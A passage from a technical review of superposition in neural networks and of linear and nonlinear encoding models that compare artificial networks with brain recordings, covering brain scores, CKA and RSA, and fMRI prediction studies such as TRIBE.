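The new evidence most directly challenges the claim that networks put unrelated features in the same neurons because they have too few to keep them separate. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret. He also thinks that he and Olah misinterpreted the circuit with the car and the dogs, because no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to store the car.

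Under superposition, a smaller network should also pack more unrelated features into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones mostly used broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) summarises a similar result from the essay, in which layers with very few neurons stayed interpretable. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues may have behaved differently because their features were mostly independent, whereas kinds of car look alike. The word network of Prieto and colleagues also grouped related features when it had few hidden units.

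Counting poles separately misses one form of superposition. In the earlier code $h=f_1-f_2$, a single unit represents two features with opposite signs. Each pole represents only one feature, so the unit passes Cammarata's test even though it holds two features in one dimension. A layer in which every pole represented a single feature could still represent up to twice as many features as it has neurons.

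Features may also correspond to combinations of neurons. If each of a hundred neurons has one general job, there are 161,700 possible combinations of three, which is one way a model could store more facts than it has neurons. Shone and Dunlap's result on facts is consistent with this. The circles and curves of the previous section also involve several directions, and descriptions of single neurons do not reveal their shape. Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

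Superposition may still occur in the residual stream. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that use most of their capacity. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The work of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites a result from splitting a model's weights into components, in which there were fewer active MLP components than neurons.

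The numbers of neurons and dimensions make her distinction plausible. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap. By the bound given earlier, the typical overlap is at least 0.016. If 100,000 neurons contributed equally strongly and with random signs, reading any one of them along its own direction would pick up about five times as much interference as signal. Later layers can therefore hardly read every neuron's contribution separately. But many neurons may write the same feature, so this does not prove that the stream represents more features than it has dimensions.

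Overlap in the residual stream also makes it harder to work out how neurons influence one another. The direct weight from neuron $i$ to the gate of a later neuron $j$ is $g_j\cdot w_i$ (ignoring the rescaling of the stream), which is rarely exactly zero, even if the two neurons are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that a perfect set of features would have the same problem, because features also interact through the residual stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many such weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. A large weight between two neurons with clear descriptions therefore does not by itself show that one affects the other in practice.

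## What linear regression between two sets of units can show

A linear encoding model can also use the units of another network as its predictors. Many researchers use such models to compare artificial networks with brains, or with each other, without naming any variables.

### Brain scores

To compare an artificial network with a brain area, researchers present the same inputs to both. They fit a linear model that predicts the response of each recorded neuron or voxel from the network's activity vector, test it on held-out inputs, and call its accuracy a brain score. Maier and colleagues describe this as the dominant way to test whether a model's representations match the brain's. Scores for vision, hearing and language have risen as models and their training data have grown.

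*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for one part of Brain-Score, a widely used set of benchmarks. The data are the responses of 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques to 3,200 images of objects. The procedure divides the images into ten parts and predicts the responses to each part with a regression fitted to the other nine. The score is the median correlation across sites between predicted and recorded responses, averaged over the ten parts and divided by a noise ceiling of 0.82. This ceiling is the correlation between two halves of the recorded trials, both of which contain noise. A perfect model has no noise and could exceed it, so dividing by the ceiling makes the scores somewhat too high but doesn't change the ranking of models.

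Other studies vary the details. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), for example, uses ridge regression on every other layer of a network and chooses the penalty separately for each voxel or neuron.

A high score shows only that each recorded response is close to a weighted sum of the network's units on the inputs tested. People usually take it to mean that the network and the brain area represent similar things, and often go on to favour one architecture or training method over another. But the network may represent much more than the brain area does. If one network has separate units for colour, shape and size, and another has only a colour unit, the first predicts the second perfectly, while the second explains only a third of the variance in the first.

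### Low scores for networks with the same features

Superposition can make linear regression predict one network's units poorly from another's, even when both networks represent exactly the same features. Suppose networks A and B each represent three colours with two units. In A, one unit's response is red minus green and the other's is blue. In B, one unit's response is red and the other's is green minus blue. If the colours are rare and independent, a ReLU decoder can recover all three almost perfectly from either network.

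A linear model that predicts B from A does much worse. It predicts B's red unit with an $R^2$ of 1/2, the limit for any linear readout when two independent, equally variable features share one axis. It reaches 0.75 for B's other unit and explains two thirds of B's total variance. If two other networks each represent four features, with one unit per feature, and share three of them, regression predicts three of the four units perfectly and explains three quarters of the variance. This pair scores higher than A and B, even though each network has a feature that the other lacks.

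Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare networks without fitting any weights. Both compute the similarity between the activity vectors for each pair of inputs within each network, then measure how well the two networks' similarities agree. They rank the two examples in the same order as regression does.

| Pair of networks | Features in common | Regression $R^2$ | RSA or CKA |
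|---|---|---|---|
| Three features in two units, arranged differently | 3 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Four features in four units | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* derives the general result from the additive model. Let the two activity vectors be $h_a=W_af$ and $h_b=W_bf$, with the same $d$ features but different directions. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear prediction of $h_b$ from $h_a$ is $Ch_a$, with

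$$C=W_bW_a^\top(W_aW_a^\top)^{-1},\qquad R^2=1-\frac{\lVert W_b-CW_a\rVert^2}{\lVert W_b\rVert^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Only the feature directions matter in this formula. Each row of $W_b$ lists the weights of all the features in one target unit, and regression can reproduce only the part of that row that is a weighted sum of the rows of $W_a$. A source with $m$ units has only $m$ rows, so if the two networks arrange their features independently and at random, the expected $R^2$ is about $m/d$.

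For RSA and CKA, the similarity between two inputs with feature values $f$ and $f'$ is $f^\top Gf'$, where $G=W^\top W$ contains the overlaps between feature directions. With many inputs, the feature values average out and both measures approach

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}},$$

which is the cosine between the two tables of overlaps. For independent, normally distributed weights and $m$ units in each network, this is about $m/(m+d+1)$.

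Two networks that represent the same 1,000 features with 100 units each should therefore score about 0.10 on regression and 0.09 on RSA or CKA. Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched the formulas. If 32 features are active at a time, about 110 units are enough for sparse optimisation to recover them, ignoring an unknown constant. So two networks can score near 0.1 even if the same features are recoverable from both.

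Simulations in which the networks shared only some of their features also produced reversals like the one in the table. The formula shows how much compression must differ for a reversal to occur. Suppose each network has 1,000 features, with about 50 active at a time. If the networks share all their features, but one has 450 units and the other 150, the expected CKA is about 0.20. If they share only 70% of their features but have 450 units each, it is about 0.22. Compression may also help explain why larger models tend to get higher alignment scores, since having more units lets them compress their features less.

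The derivation assumes uncorrelated features, but real features often occur together. Regression can then use one feature to predict another, and the two networks may also learn similar arrangements of features. If their feature directions were identical, superposition would not lower their scores. According to the paper, its qualitative conclusions should still hold when features are correlated, but it does not measure the effect of correlations.

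Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, checked whether trained networks arrange the same features differently. They trained pairs of toy networks on 64 sparse features, with 8, 16 or 32 units and different random starting weights. They then compared how the units weighted the features that both networks in a pair represented. For almost every unit, even the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Differences in arrangement lower the scores of measures that match individual units even more than they lower regression scores. For instance, a unit that represents a single feature has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ with a unit that mixes that feature equally with two others.

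### Extracting the features before comparing networks

If different arrangements cause the low scores, extracting the features first should raise the scores. For regression, extracting them from the source network is enough, because a linear model can recombine them to match the target's units.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* tests this on artificial data with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 are active at a time. Pairs of networks learned to compress the features in a way that a sparse encoder could undo. Regression from one network's activity to the other's got worse as compression increased. Regression that used the recovered features as predictors kept a score near 1 until the networks had too few units for the features to be recovered.

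Sparse autoencoders trained only on the activity restored much of the lost score. However, they were set up with the correct numbers of total and active latents, which nobody knows for a real network.

The next test used two pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINO, with 630 pairs of layers and 50,000 photographs. In most cases, sparse autoencoder latents from one layer predicted the other layer's activity better than the original activity did. Joint training weakens this evidence, because the two layers' autoencoders were trained together, partly to reconstruct each layer from the other's latents. They had therefore already learned a nonlinear mapping to the target layer, which could improve the prediction without any superposition. The paper includes no tests on biological recordings.

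Longon and colleagues avoid this problem by training each sparse autoencoder only on its source network. They compared image networks trained from different starting weights and found that latents from one network generally predicted the other network's units better than that first network's original units did. Regression usually did worse with latents in place of the units in both networks than with no latents, probably because the errors of two imperfect autoencoders add up. All three researchers also worked on the 2026 paper, so this evidence is not fully independent.

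They also predicted fMRI responses in the higher visual areas of four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. For the person whose results they report in detail, using latents improved the predictions by 13.9% for the network ResNet50 and by 3.5% for a vision transformer. The other three showed similar patterns. These gains fit the superposition account, but Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may be building useful new features rather than recovering the ones the network uses. For ResNet50, they used only activity from the centre of the image, so a model with access to the whole layer might gain less.

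The gain does not extend to every kind of data. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026), latents from language models predicted voxel responses nearly as well as the models' original activity. If superposition were the main limit on these predictions, and the latents recovered the features well, we would expect the latents to predict better than the original activity. But current dictionaries recover features imperfectly, so superposition could still be the main limit.

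### Similar scores for different architectures

Researchers cannot check a model against a brain's true architecture because it is unknown, so Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used artificial networks in place of the brain. They treated each of six image networks in turn as the unknown system, including convolutional networks, a transformer and the recurrent network CORnet-S. The candidate models had the same six architectures, and the correct candidate nearly always had different starting weights from the target. The data had no noise, and regression predicted 3,000 units per layer, far more than a typical recording provides.

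The correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but not for several layers of three of the networks. Some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, scored as most similar to the recurrent CORnet-S. This matters because, as Han and colleagues note, an earlier study had argued for recurrent connections in the visual system partly because recurrent networks predicted neural responses better.

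CKA always gave the correct network the highest score, though some wrong ones came close. The margin grew when Han and colleagues used all the target's units instead of a sample. Realistic images also separated the architectures better than textures and noise did. However, there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of every other kind, so the amount of data may explain part of this difference.

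In practice, the brain's exact architecture will not be among the candidate models, and researchers mostly want to identify its general type. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 vision transformers, leaving out the target's own architecture. The two groups' scores overlapped for almost all layers, so which type scores higher can depend on which networks a researcher includes.

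Han and colleagues found that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet with different starting weights. A model's score can therefore be far from perfect even when its architecture exactly matches that of the system it predicts. One possible reason is that the two networks arrange the same features differently, although the study did not test for superposition.

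Huang and colleagues show that the score can also change a lot within one architecture. Their method alters a trained network's weights in many small steps, chosen to barely affect its outputs, and can use these changes to make the network better or worse at predicting brain activity. With a leading vision transformer, they moved the inferotemporal score between 0.618 and 0.719, while the network's top answer stayed the same for at least 94% of images. This range of 0.101 is larger than the range of 0.074 across seven different architectures.

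The range of 0.10 exaggerates the effect, because it was measured partly on the images and recording sites used to guide the changes. On new images and sites, the range was 0.039, about half the spread between architectures. A smaller transformer's score moved from 0.546 to 0.627 on held-out images. Ordinary training may rarely produce networks this extreme, but a difference of a few hundredths between two models is weak evidence about their architectures.

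A good prediction may also come from something much simpler than the features of interest. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* describes voxels that respond to how difficult a text is to process. A model using only surprisal (how unexpected each word is) predicted their responses as well as one that also used the language model's features. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) required language-model features to predict held-out brain responses better than nuisance variables and strict controls, and none of its comparisons met that standard. A brain score should therefore be reported with the score of the simplest plausible alternative.

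### Matching the mapping to the question

The main defence of linear regression is that a more flexible mapping could perform computations that would then be credited to the source network. *Beyond linear regression* (Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of testing whether an early or a late layer of a convolutional network better predicts the inferotemporal cortex. A powerful nonlinear mapping could compute the late layer's features from the early layer, and the difference between the layers would disappear. A linear mapping can use only what is already explicit in a layer's code.

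Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that the weights can represent the measurement process, since electrodes sample a few neurons and voxels average over many. They also point out that linear regression is quite permissive, because it gives each response its own weighted mixture of all the source's units. RSA normally allows no reweighting. A compromise is to give each unit, or even a whole layer, a single weight for all the responses.

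Ivanova and colleagues argue that the choice should follow the research goal, and that few goals require a linear mapping.

| Goal | Suitable mapping |
|---|---|
| Test whether responses contain information about some features | Any that predicts held-out data |
| Find which of several feature sets fits best | Limited, often linear |
| Measure the contribution of each named feature | Linear, preferably with few nonzero weights |
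| Simulate experiments on a computer | Whichever predicts best |
| Imitate how later neurons read a code | Few inputs, possibly with a simple nonlinearity |

They especially criticize the claim that linear models imitate downstream neurons. That claim can apply only to decoding models, since encoding models run in the opposite direction. Even for decoding, a linear model can be too weak, because real neurons combine their limited sets of inputs nonlinearly. It can also be too powerful, because it can use every voxel in a region, or signals from the whole brain that no single area receives. A linear decoder can also exploit accidents of measurement. For example, it can decode the orientation of a pattern from large-scale biases across voxels in the primary visual cortex, which differ from the activity of the orientation-selective columns there.

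Ivanova and colleagues propose measuring the complexity of a mapping instead of calling it linear or nonlinear. One could count its parameters, but this gives the same score to a mapping that uses three features and one that uses 500 if both started with the same list of features. Description length, the amount of information needed to specify the fitted mapping, can distinguish the two, but it depends on the coding scheme. A third option is to measure how many training examples the mapping needs to reach a given accuracy. If two feature sets predict equally well, the one that needs the simpler mapping is arguably the better match.

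Superposition is a good example of why the choice of mapping should depend on the question. Linear regression on the original activity is suited to testing what a weighted sum of one network's units can predict about another network. To find out whether two networks contain the same features, extracting the features first makes more sense, even though this makes the whole mapping nonlinear. Longon and colleagues fitted the extraction step without using the target's responses, which makes the step less likely to create the similarity it is supposed to detect.

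## How nonlinear encoding models are built and how they perform

Researchers can use a more flexible encoding model when variables interact or when the response to one variable is nonlinear. Such models usually require more data and give results that are harder to interpret.

### Families of models

| Family | Predicted response | What it can repair | What people can interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
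| Fixed nonlinear features | $b+\sum_j w_j\phi_j(x)$ | Whatever the chosen features express | The weight of each feature |
| Nonlinear output function | $g\big(b+\sum_j w_jx_j\big)$ | Thresholds, saturation and the interactions they cause | One weight per variable and one curve |
| Additive smooth curves | $b+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$ | Curvature | One curve per variable |
| Product terms | $b+\sum_j w_jx_j+\sum_{j<k}w_{jk}x_jx_k$ | Interactions between pairs | The weight of each pair |
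| Kernels and Gaussian processes | $b+\sum_t\alpha_t\,k(x,x_t)$ | Both | Mostly the assumed similarity between inputs |
| Deep networks | Several layers of learned features | Both | The results of simulated experiments |

With fixed features, the researcher chooses the nonlinear functions, such as the sine and cosine of the day number, and fits only their weights. Oliver, Ocker and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling mouse visual cortex*, explain why this suits single neurons. The mapping from picture to response is nonlinear and has many dimensions, but an experiment yields only limited, noisy data for each neuron. A well-chosen transformation of the picture leaves only a linear mapping to fit. If the features are badly chosen, a linear model of them will still fail.

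An output function applies a nonlinearity to the whole weighted sum. Neuron C from the earlier table fires at 10 spikes per second for red squares and at 2 for everything else, so its firing rate is exactly $2+\mathrm{ReLU}(8c+8s-8)$. An output function adds only a few parameters to a linear model. But if the function only increases, the model cannot fit a crossing interaction such as XOR.

An additive model gives each variable its own curve, which is easy to plot and interpret. This works for a voxel whose response rises with contrast and then levels off. However, an additive model cannot produce interactions between its variables. For variables with only two values, it is no better than a linear model, because a straight line can pass through any two points.

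Product terms let a linear model capture interactions between features, but there are often too many of them to fit. A set of 10,920 image features has about 60 million pairs, and an fMRI experiment may use fewer than 2,000 pictures. Researchers therefore have to select a few products in advance or penalise their weights heavily.

Kernel methods avoid listing the products. They predict the response to a new input from the responses to the training inputs, using a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. After subtracting the mean response, the weights are $\alpha=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}r$, where $K$ holds the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, $r$ holds the responses and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. If colour and shape are coded as $-1$ and $+1$, one common kernel is

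$$(1+cc'+ss')^2=3+2cc'+2ss'+2(cs)(c's').$$

The last term contains the interaction $cs$, so the model can fit it without a separate predictor. This kernel also penalises the interaction and the main effects equally. A Gaussian process with the same kernel and a noise variance of $\lambda$ makes the same predictions and also estimates their uncertainty. With 10,000 training inputs, $K$ has 100 million entries, so large datasets usually require approximations.

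This flexibility does not make up for missing conditions. If nobody had recorded the red square for the neuron with rates of 5, 10, 10 and 30, the kernel above would treat it as equally similar to the three other coloured shapes. The model would therefore predict their average, 8.3, which is further from the true rate of 30 than the additive model's prediction of 15.

Deep networks learn their features. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* distinguishes task-driven models, which take their features from a network trained on another visual task, from data-driven models, which train the whole network on recorded responses. A task-driven model with a linear readout counts as a fixed-feature model, however deep the network is, because only the readout is fitted to the recorded responses. Learning the features from responses takes far more data, which researchers get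 by training one network on thousands of neurons at once.

### Additive curves for voxels in the primary visual cortex

Vu, Ravikumar and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and Decoding V1 fMRI Responses to Natural Images*, tested whether additive curves improve on carefully chosen fixed features. They used existing recordings of 1,331 voxels in one person's primary visual cortex (V1). Over about ten hours in the scanner, the person saw 1,750 greyscale photographs twice each, used to train the models, and 120 new ones 13 times each, used to test them.

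The features came from 10,920 Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches of different sizes, orientations and positions. For each wavelet $j$, the contrast energy $X_j$ measures the strength of stripes of that width and orientation at that place in the photograph. Computing $X_j$ involves squaring weighted sums of pixel values, which produces products of pixel values, so the fixed features include many interactions between pixels. The question was whether the voxels respond linearly to these features.

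An earlier model of the same data used a weighted sum of $\sqrt{X_j}$, and a later one replaced the square root with $\log(1+\sqrt{X_j})$. Both transformations approximate the way responses level off at high contrast. When Vu and colleagues plotted the square-root model's errors against its predictions, they found a curved pattern in almost every voxel. They then let the data determine the curves:

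$$\mu_v(s)=\beta_{v0}+\sum_j f_{vj}\big(\log(1+\sqrt{X_j(s)})\big).$$

Here $\mu_v(s)$ is the predicted response of voxel $v$ to photograph $s$, and each $f_{vj}$ is a smooth curve with about four free parameters. To keep the model sparse, the fitting procedure minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the curves. For each feature in turn, it fits a smooth curve to the part of the response that the other features leave unexplained, then shrinks the curve, removing it if it is small enough.

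Fitting all 10,920 features would have taken too long, so each voxel's model used only the 500 that correlated best with that voxel's response. This selection can drop a feature with a U-shaped effect that the model could have fitted, because the feature's correlation with the response can be near zero.

The additive model predicted responses to new photographs clearly better than the square-root and logarithmic models. Among voxels where both models in a comparison had an $R^2$ above 0.1, its median gain was 26.4% over the square-root model and 19.9% over the logarithmic one. The logarithmic model gained only 5.5% over the square-root model. In one voxel, chosen because the models differed so much there, $R^2$ was 0.26 for the square-root model, 0.42 for the logarithmic model and 0.57 for the additive model.

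The better fit also changed which features that voxel seemed to respond to. The square-root model used 7 features, the logarithmic model 29 and the additive model 53. Vu and colleagues explain that errors from the wrong curve can hide weak effects of other features, so the selection procedure leaves those features out. The additive model also gave the voxel a wider receptive field (the region of the visual field that affects its response). A linear model can make a voxel look more selective than it is. The curves do not show whether the nonlinearity comes from neurons or from blood flow, and all the data come from one person.

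### Inverting an encoding model by Bayes' rule

Vu and colleagues also used their encoding model to work out which photograph the person had seen. Suppose each voxel's response $y_v$ is its predicted response plus independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_v^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of photograph $s$ given all the responses is

$$p(s\mid y)\;\propto\;P(s)\,\exp\!\left(-\sum_v\frac{(y_v-\mu_v(s))^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\right).$$

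The exponential is the likelihood, which measures how well the encoding model's predictions for $s$ match the recorded responses. $P(s)$ is the prior, the probability of the photograph before anyone looks at the responses. If all candidates have the same prior, the most probable photograph is the one that minimises

$$\sum_v\frac{(y_v-\mu_v(s))^2}{\sigma_v^2}.$$

Take two photographs, A and B, and voxels with a noise variance of 1 that all respond with 3.5.

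| Predicted responses to A and B | Prior odds of A to B | Voxels | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 and 4 | 9 to 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 2 and 4 | 9 to 1 | 10 | 99.96% |
| 2 and 6 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 12% |

A strong prior reverses the answer when there is only one voxel, but not when there are ten. In the last row, a linear encoding model predicts a response of 6 to B, but the real response levels off at 4, so the same measurement favours A. The ten voxels provide this much evidence only if their noise is independent. If they all shared the same noise, they would provide no more evidence than one voxel, but the formula would still give 99.96%.

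With 11,500 candidate photographs, the two models with fixed transformations identified the wrong one about 40% of the time, compared with about 28% for the additive model. Each model used the 400 voxels it had fitted best. When Vu and colleagues included many poorly fitted voxels, the three models did about equally well, so the additive model's advantage depends on selecting well-fitted voxels. The prior also makes the task easier, because it gives every photograph outside the candidate set a probability of zero, and the correct one was always in the set.

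Inverting an encoding model can solve a problem that a linear decoder cannot. On the weekday circle, inversion means choosing the day whose predicted responses are closest to the recorded ones, and this correctly identifies all seven days when there is no noise.

For a linear encoding model with a Gaussian prior, however, inversion gives another linear decoder. Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues (2017), in *Deep adversarial neural decoding*, used this to reconstruct faces from fMRI. They described each face by 699 numbers from a face-recognition network, in a list $z$, and modelled the responses as $B^\top z$ plus noise with covariance $\Sigma$. With a prior centred on zero and a variance of 1 for each number, the most probable list is

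$$\hat z=(B\Sigma^{-1}B^\top+I)^{-1}B\Sigma^{-1}y .$$

For one feature and one voxel with a weight of 1, the estimate is $\hat z=y/(1+\sigma^2)$. This gives $0.91y$ if the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.1 and $0.5y$ if it is 1. The feature's average value is zero, so the reconstruction gets closer to an average face as the noise increases.

A second network then turned the 699 numbers into a picture. It was trained on about 200,000 portraits, so it would tend to produce a plausible face even from uninformative responses. A realistic reconstruction is therefore poor evidence about the brain. Identification is a better test, and the correct face was identified 57–62% of the time, compared with 3–8% by chance. Accuracy was no lower among faces of the same gender or ethnicity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn more generally that complex priors make reconstructions harder to interpret.

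Priors can also describe the brain rather than the stimulus. *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference* (Guo, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses the shape of the cortex to constrain which patterns of activity are likely. Its decoder was more accurate than three others on four datasets, including for people whose data was not used in training. But the decoders also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not measure how much the prior contributes.

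### Deep models of mouse visual cortex

Recordings from mice now provide enough data to train deep networks on neural responses. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* uses recordings of 29,608 neurons from the primary visual cortex of six mice, which saw between 32,440 and 52,868 natural images. The network has four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image and learn features shared by all the neurons. Each neuron has its own linear readout of those features.

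The readout saves parameters by multiplying three short lists of weights, one each for horizontal position, vertical position and type of feature. On a grid of 30 by 30 positions with 100 types of feature, a full set of weights would contain 90,000 numbers per neuron, while the three lists contain 160. The lists are also easier to interpret, because they show roughly where in the image the neuron responds and to which learned features. This readout suits a neuron that responds to the same features throughout one compact region, but it cannot represent a neuron that responds to different features in different places.

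The test set consists of 500 images, each shown ten times so that the noise can be estimated. The score is the share of the explainable variance that the model predicts. The researchers kept only the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably to the test images, so the scores do not apply to the other half of the recorded population.

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) tested a model of mouse visual cortex on types of stimuli it had not been trained on. This is harder than predicting responses to new images of a familiar kind, which share many regularities with the training images that a flexible network can exploit. New types of stimuli share fewer of these regularities, so they better test whether a network has learned how the neurons respond. Even when a network predicts these responses well, measuring how much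 of its performance comes from nonlinearity requires a linear baseline with the same training data and equally good features.

### Speech: separating nonlinearity from better features

*Mind the Gap* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for fMRI responses to speech. Three people listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. The predictors were text features from the language model LLaMA and audio features from the speech-recognition model Whisper. The nonlinear mapping was a network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

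| Features | Mapping to fMRI | Average $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Linear | 3.66% |
| Text | Nonlinear | 3.79% |
| Text and audio | Linear | 4.10% |
| Text and audio | Nonlinear for each, then added | 4.18% |
| Text and audio | Fully nonlinear | 4.29% |

The headline improvement of 17.2% is from the first row to the last, so it combines two changes. Adding audio to the linear model raises $r^2$ by 0.44 percentage points, and making the mapping nonlinear then adds 0.19. If the mapping is made nonlinear first, that adds 0.13 points and audio then adds 0.50. Either way, audio accounts for at least 70% of the gain. When both models use both kinds of feature, the nonlinear model scores about 5% higher than the linear one.

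The model in the fourth row nearly separates the effect of curvature from that of interaction. It processes text and audio nonlinearly but only adds the results, so it can represent interactions among the text features but not between text and audio. Allowing text and audio to interact adds the last 0.11 points, a small effect measured in three people.

The nonlinear networks outperformed the linear model only when they predicted 512 summary patterns of brain activity, from which the researchers reconstructed the voxels. When the network with both kinds of feature predicted 80,000–90,000 voxels directly, it reached 3.83%, below the linear model's 4.10%. Han, Cho and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A linear network with the same bottleneck also reached 4.10%, so the bottleneck alone does not explain the nonlinear model's advantage.

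All the models are far from the noise ceiling. The best one has an average normalised correlation of 0.34, which corresponds to very roughly 12% of the explainable variance.

### Film: time, training data and ensembles

The Algonauts 2025 competition allowed a comparison on a larger scale. Every team received the same brain recordings from four people, about 65 hours per person, made while they watched the series *Friends* and four feature-length films. The teams then predicted the activity of 1,000 brain regions during six unfamiliar films.

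d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, won with an average correlation of 0.2146. Their model takes text, audio and video features from pretrained networks and combines them with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs*, came fourth with 0.2085, although their mapping from features to brain activity was entirely linear.

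The 3% gap overstates the benefit of nonlinearity, because the teams also averaged the predictions of different numbers of models. TRIBE combined 1,000, while the linear team averaged the best five for each region. The linear team later found that averaging the best 20 would have scored 0.2117, which reduces the gap to 1.4%. An average of linear models is still linear, so this improvement did not require nonlinearity. In *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, Scotti and Tripathy (2025) conclude that architecture hardly mattered and that averaging decided the ranking. Both belonged to the linear team, but the scores largely support their conclusion.

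Removing the transformer from TRIBE lowered its validation score from 0.31 to 0.23, which seems to show a much larger benefit from nonlinearity. But the transformer also combines information from different times, so nonlinearity may not explain the whole drop. The linear model is a useful comparison, and the scores here come from a held-out season of *Friends*.

| Change | Linear model | TRIBE |
|---|---|---|
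| From the best single set of features to all of them | 0.276 to 0.304 | 0.25 to 0.31 |
| From separate training for each person to joint training | 0.294 to 0.304 | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| Adding a filter over time (linear) or the transformer (TRIBE) | 0.200 to 0.304 | 0.23 to 0.31 |

A linear filter over time thus improves the linear model at least as much as the transformer improves TRIBE. Part of the filter's benefit comes from matching the delay of the blood-oxygen response, but a longer window helps beyond that. Widening the filter from 9 to 45 measurements (13 to 67 seconds) raised the score from 0.282 to 0.304. Removing the transformer could therefore lower TRIBE's score mostly because the model loses information about other moments in the film.

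TRIBE's average normalised correlation is 0.54, which the paper describes as 54% of the explainable variance. Squaring the correlation gives about 29%.

A successor, TRIBE v2, uses more than 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people for training and testing. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a linear model that receives the same pretrained features, and TRIBE v2 does significantly better on every dataset. This is a fairer baseline than one with simpler features, but the linear model's filter covers only nine fMRI measurements, while the transformer receives 100 seconds of film or speech. Given the competition results, a linear model with a longer window seems the obvious next comparison.

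The comparison behind TRIBE v2's largest reported gains does not separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of extra training data. After brief additional training on each new person, TRIBE v2 scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on that person alone, but it had already learned from about 450 hours of recordings from 25 other people. The linear baseline also improved when trained on many people. TRIBE v2's accuracy was still rising with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so larger datasets may improve it further.

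fMRI signals drift slowly during a session, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found that, with a long window, the model could use this drift to raise its score in regions that are otherwise hard to predict. They removed the drift before training, which made the scores lower but more meaningful.

Researchers can interpret a model like this by running simulated experiments. When d'Ascoli and colleagues showed TRIBE v2 pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, its predictions identified the brain areas known to respond to each. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original evaluation left out some equally well-established findings, such as the map of the visual field in early visual cortex. This map is hard to predict because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over all positions in the image, and a nonlinear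 mapping cannot restore the information lost. d'Ascoli and colleagues expected the averaging to harm predictions in early visual areas.

### Nonlinear probes and encoding models for artificial networks

The part of the network that computes an artificial unit's response is already a perfect nonlinear encoding model of that unit. Another model is useful only if it is simpler or uses variables that people understand. A high score doesn't show that a model is useful, because a large enough network could score well by copying the original without explaining anything.

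Kumar and colleagues directly tested nonlinear encoding models with fixed features by comparing helices, ribbons and tori. A much more flexible encoding model uses a language model to predict a neuron's activations from a description of the neuron. Neither method separates curved responses to single variables from interactions between variables. To do that, researchers could fit additive curves and a small network to the same named variables and compare their $R^2$ on held-out inputs. If both models fit the individual curves equally well, the difference in $R^2$ would measure how much the interactions matter.

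Nonlinear probes are harder to interpret than linear ones because they can compute a variable that the network does not. For example, if one unit encodes colour and another shape, a probe with a single hidden ReLU can output

$$c+s-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c+s-1),$$

which is their XOR. Its success shows that colour and shape are present but not that the network has combined them. Nonlinear probes for black and white discs likewise did well on the Othello network, which represents discs as "mine" and "yours".

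How much a nonlinear probe improves on a linear one also depends on why the linear one fails. A single ReLU removes most of the interference between two rare features that share an axis, but standard nonlinear probes failed on the onion code too.

Researchers have proposed accounting for a probe's complexity by limiting its capacity to memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring the description length of the probe together with its errors. These methods can rank probes, but researchers have not agreed on when a probe becomes too complex.

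### Matching algorithms to networks with nonlinear maps

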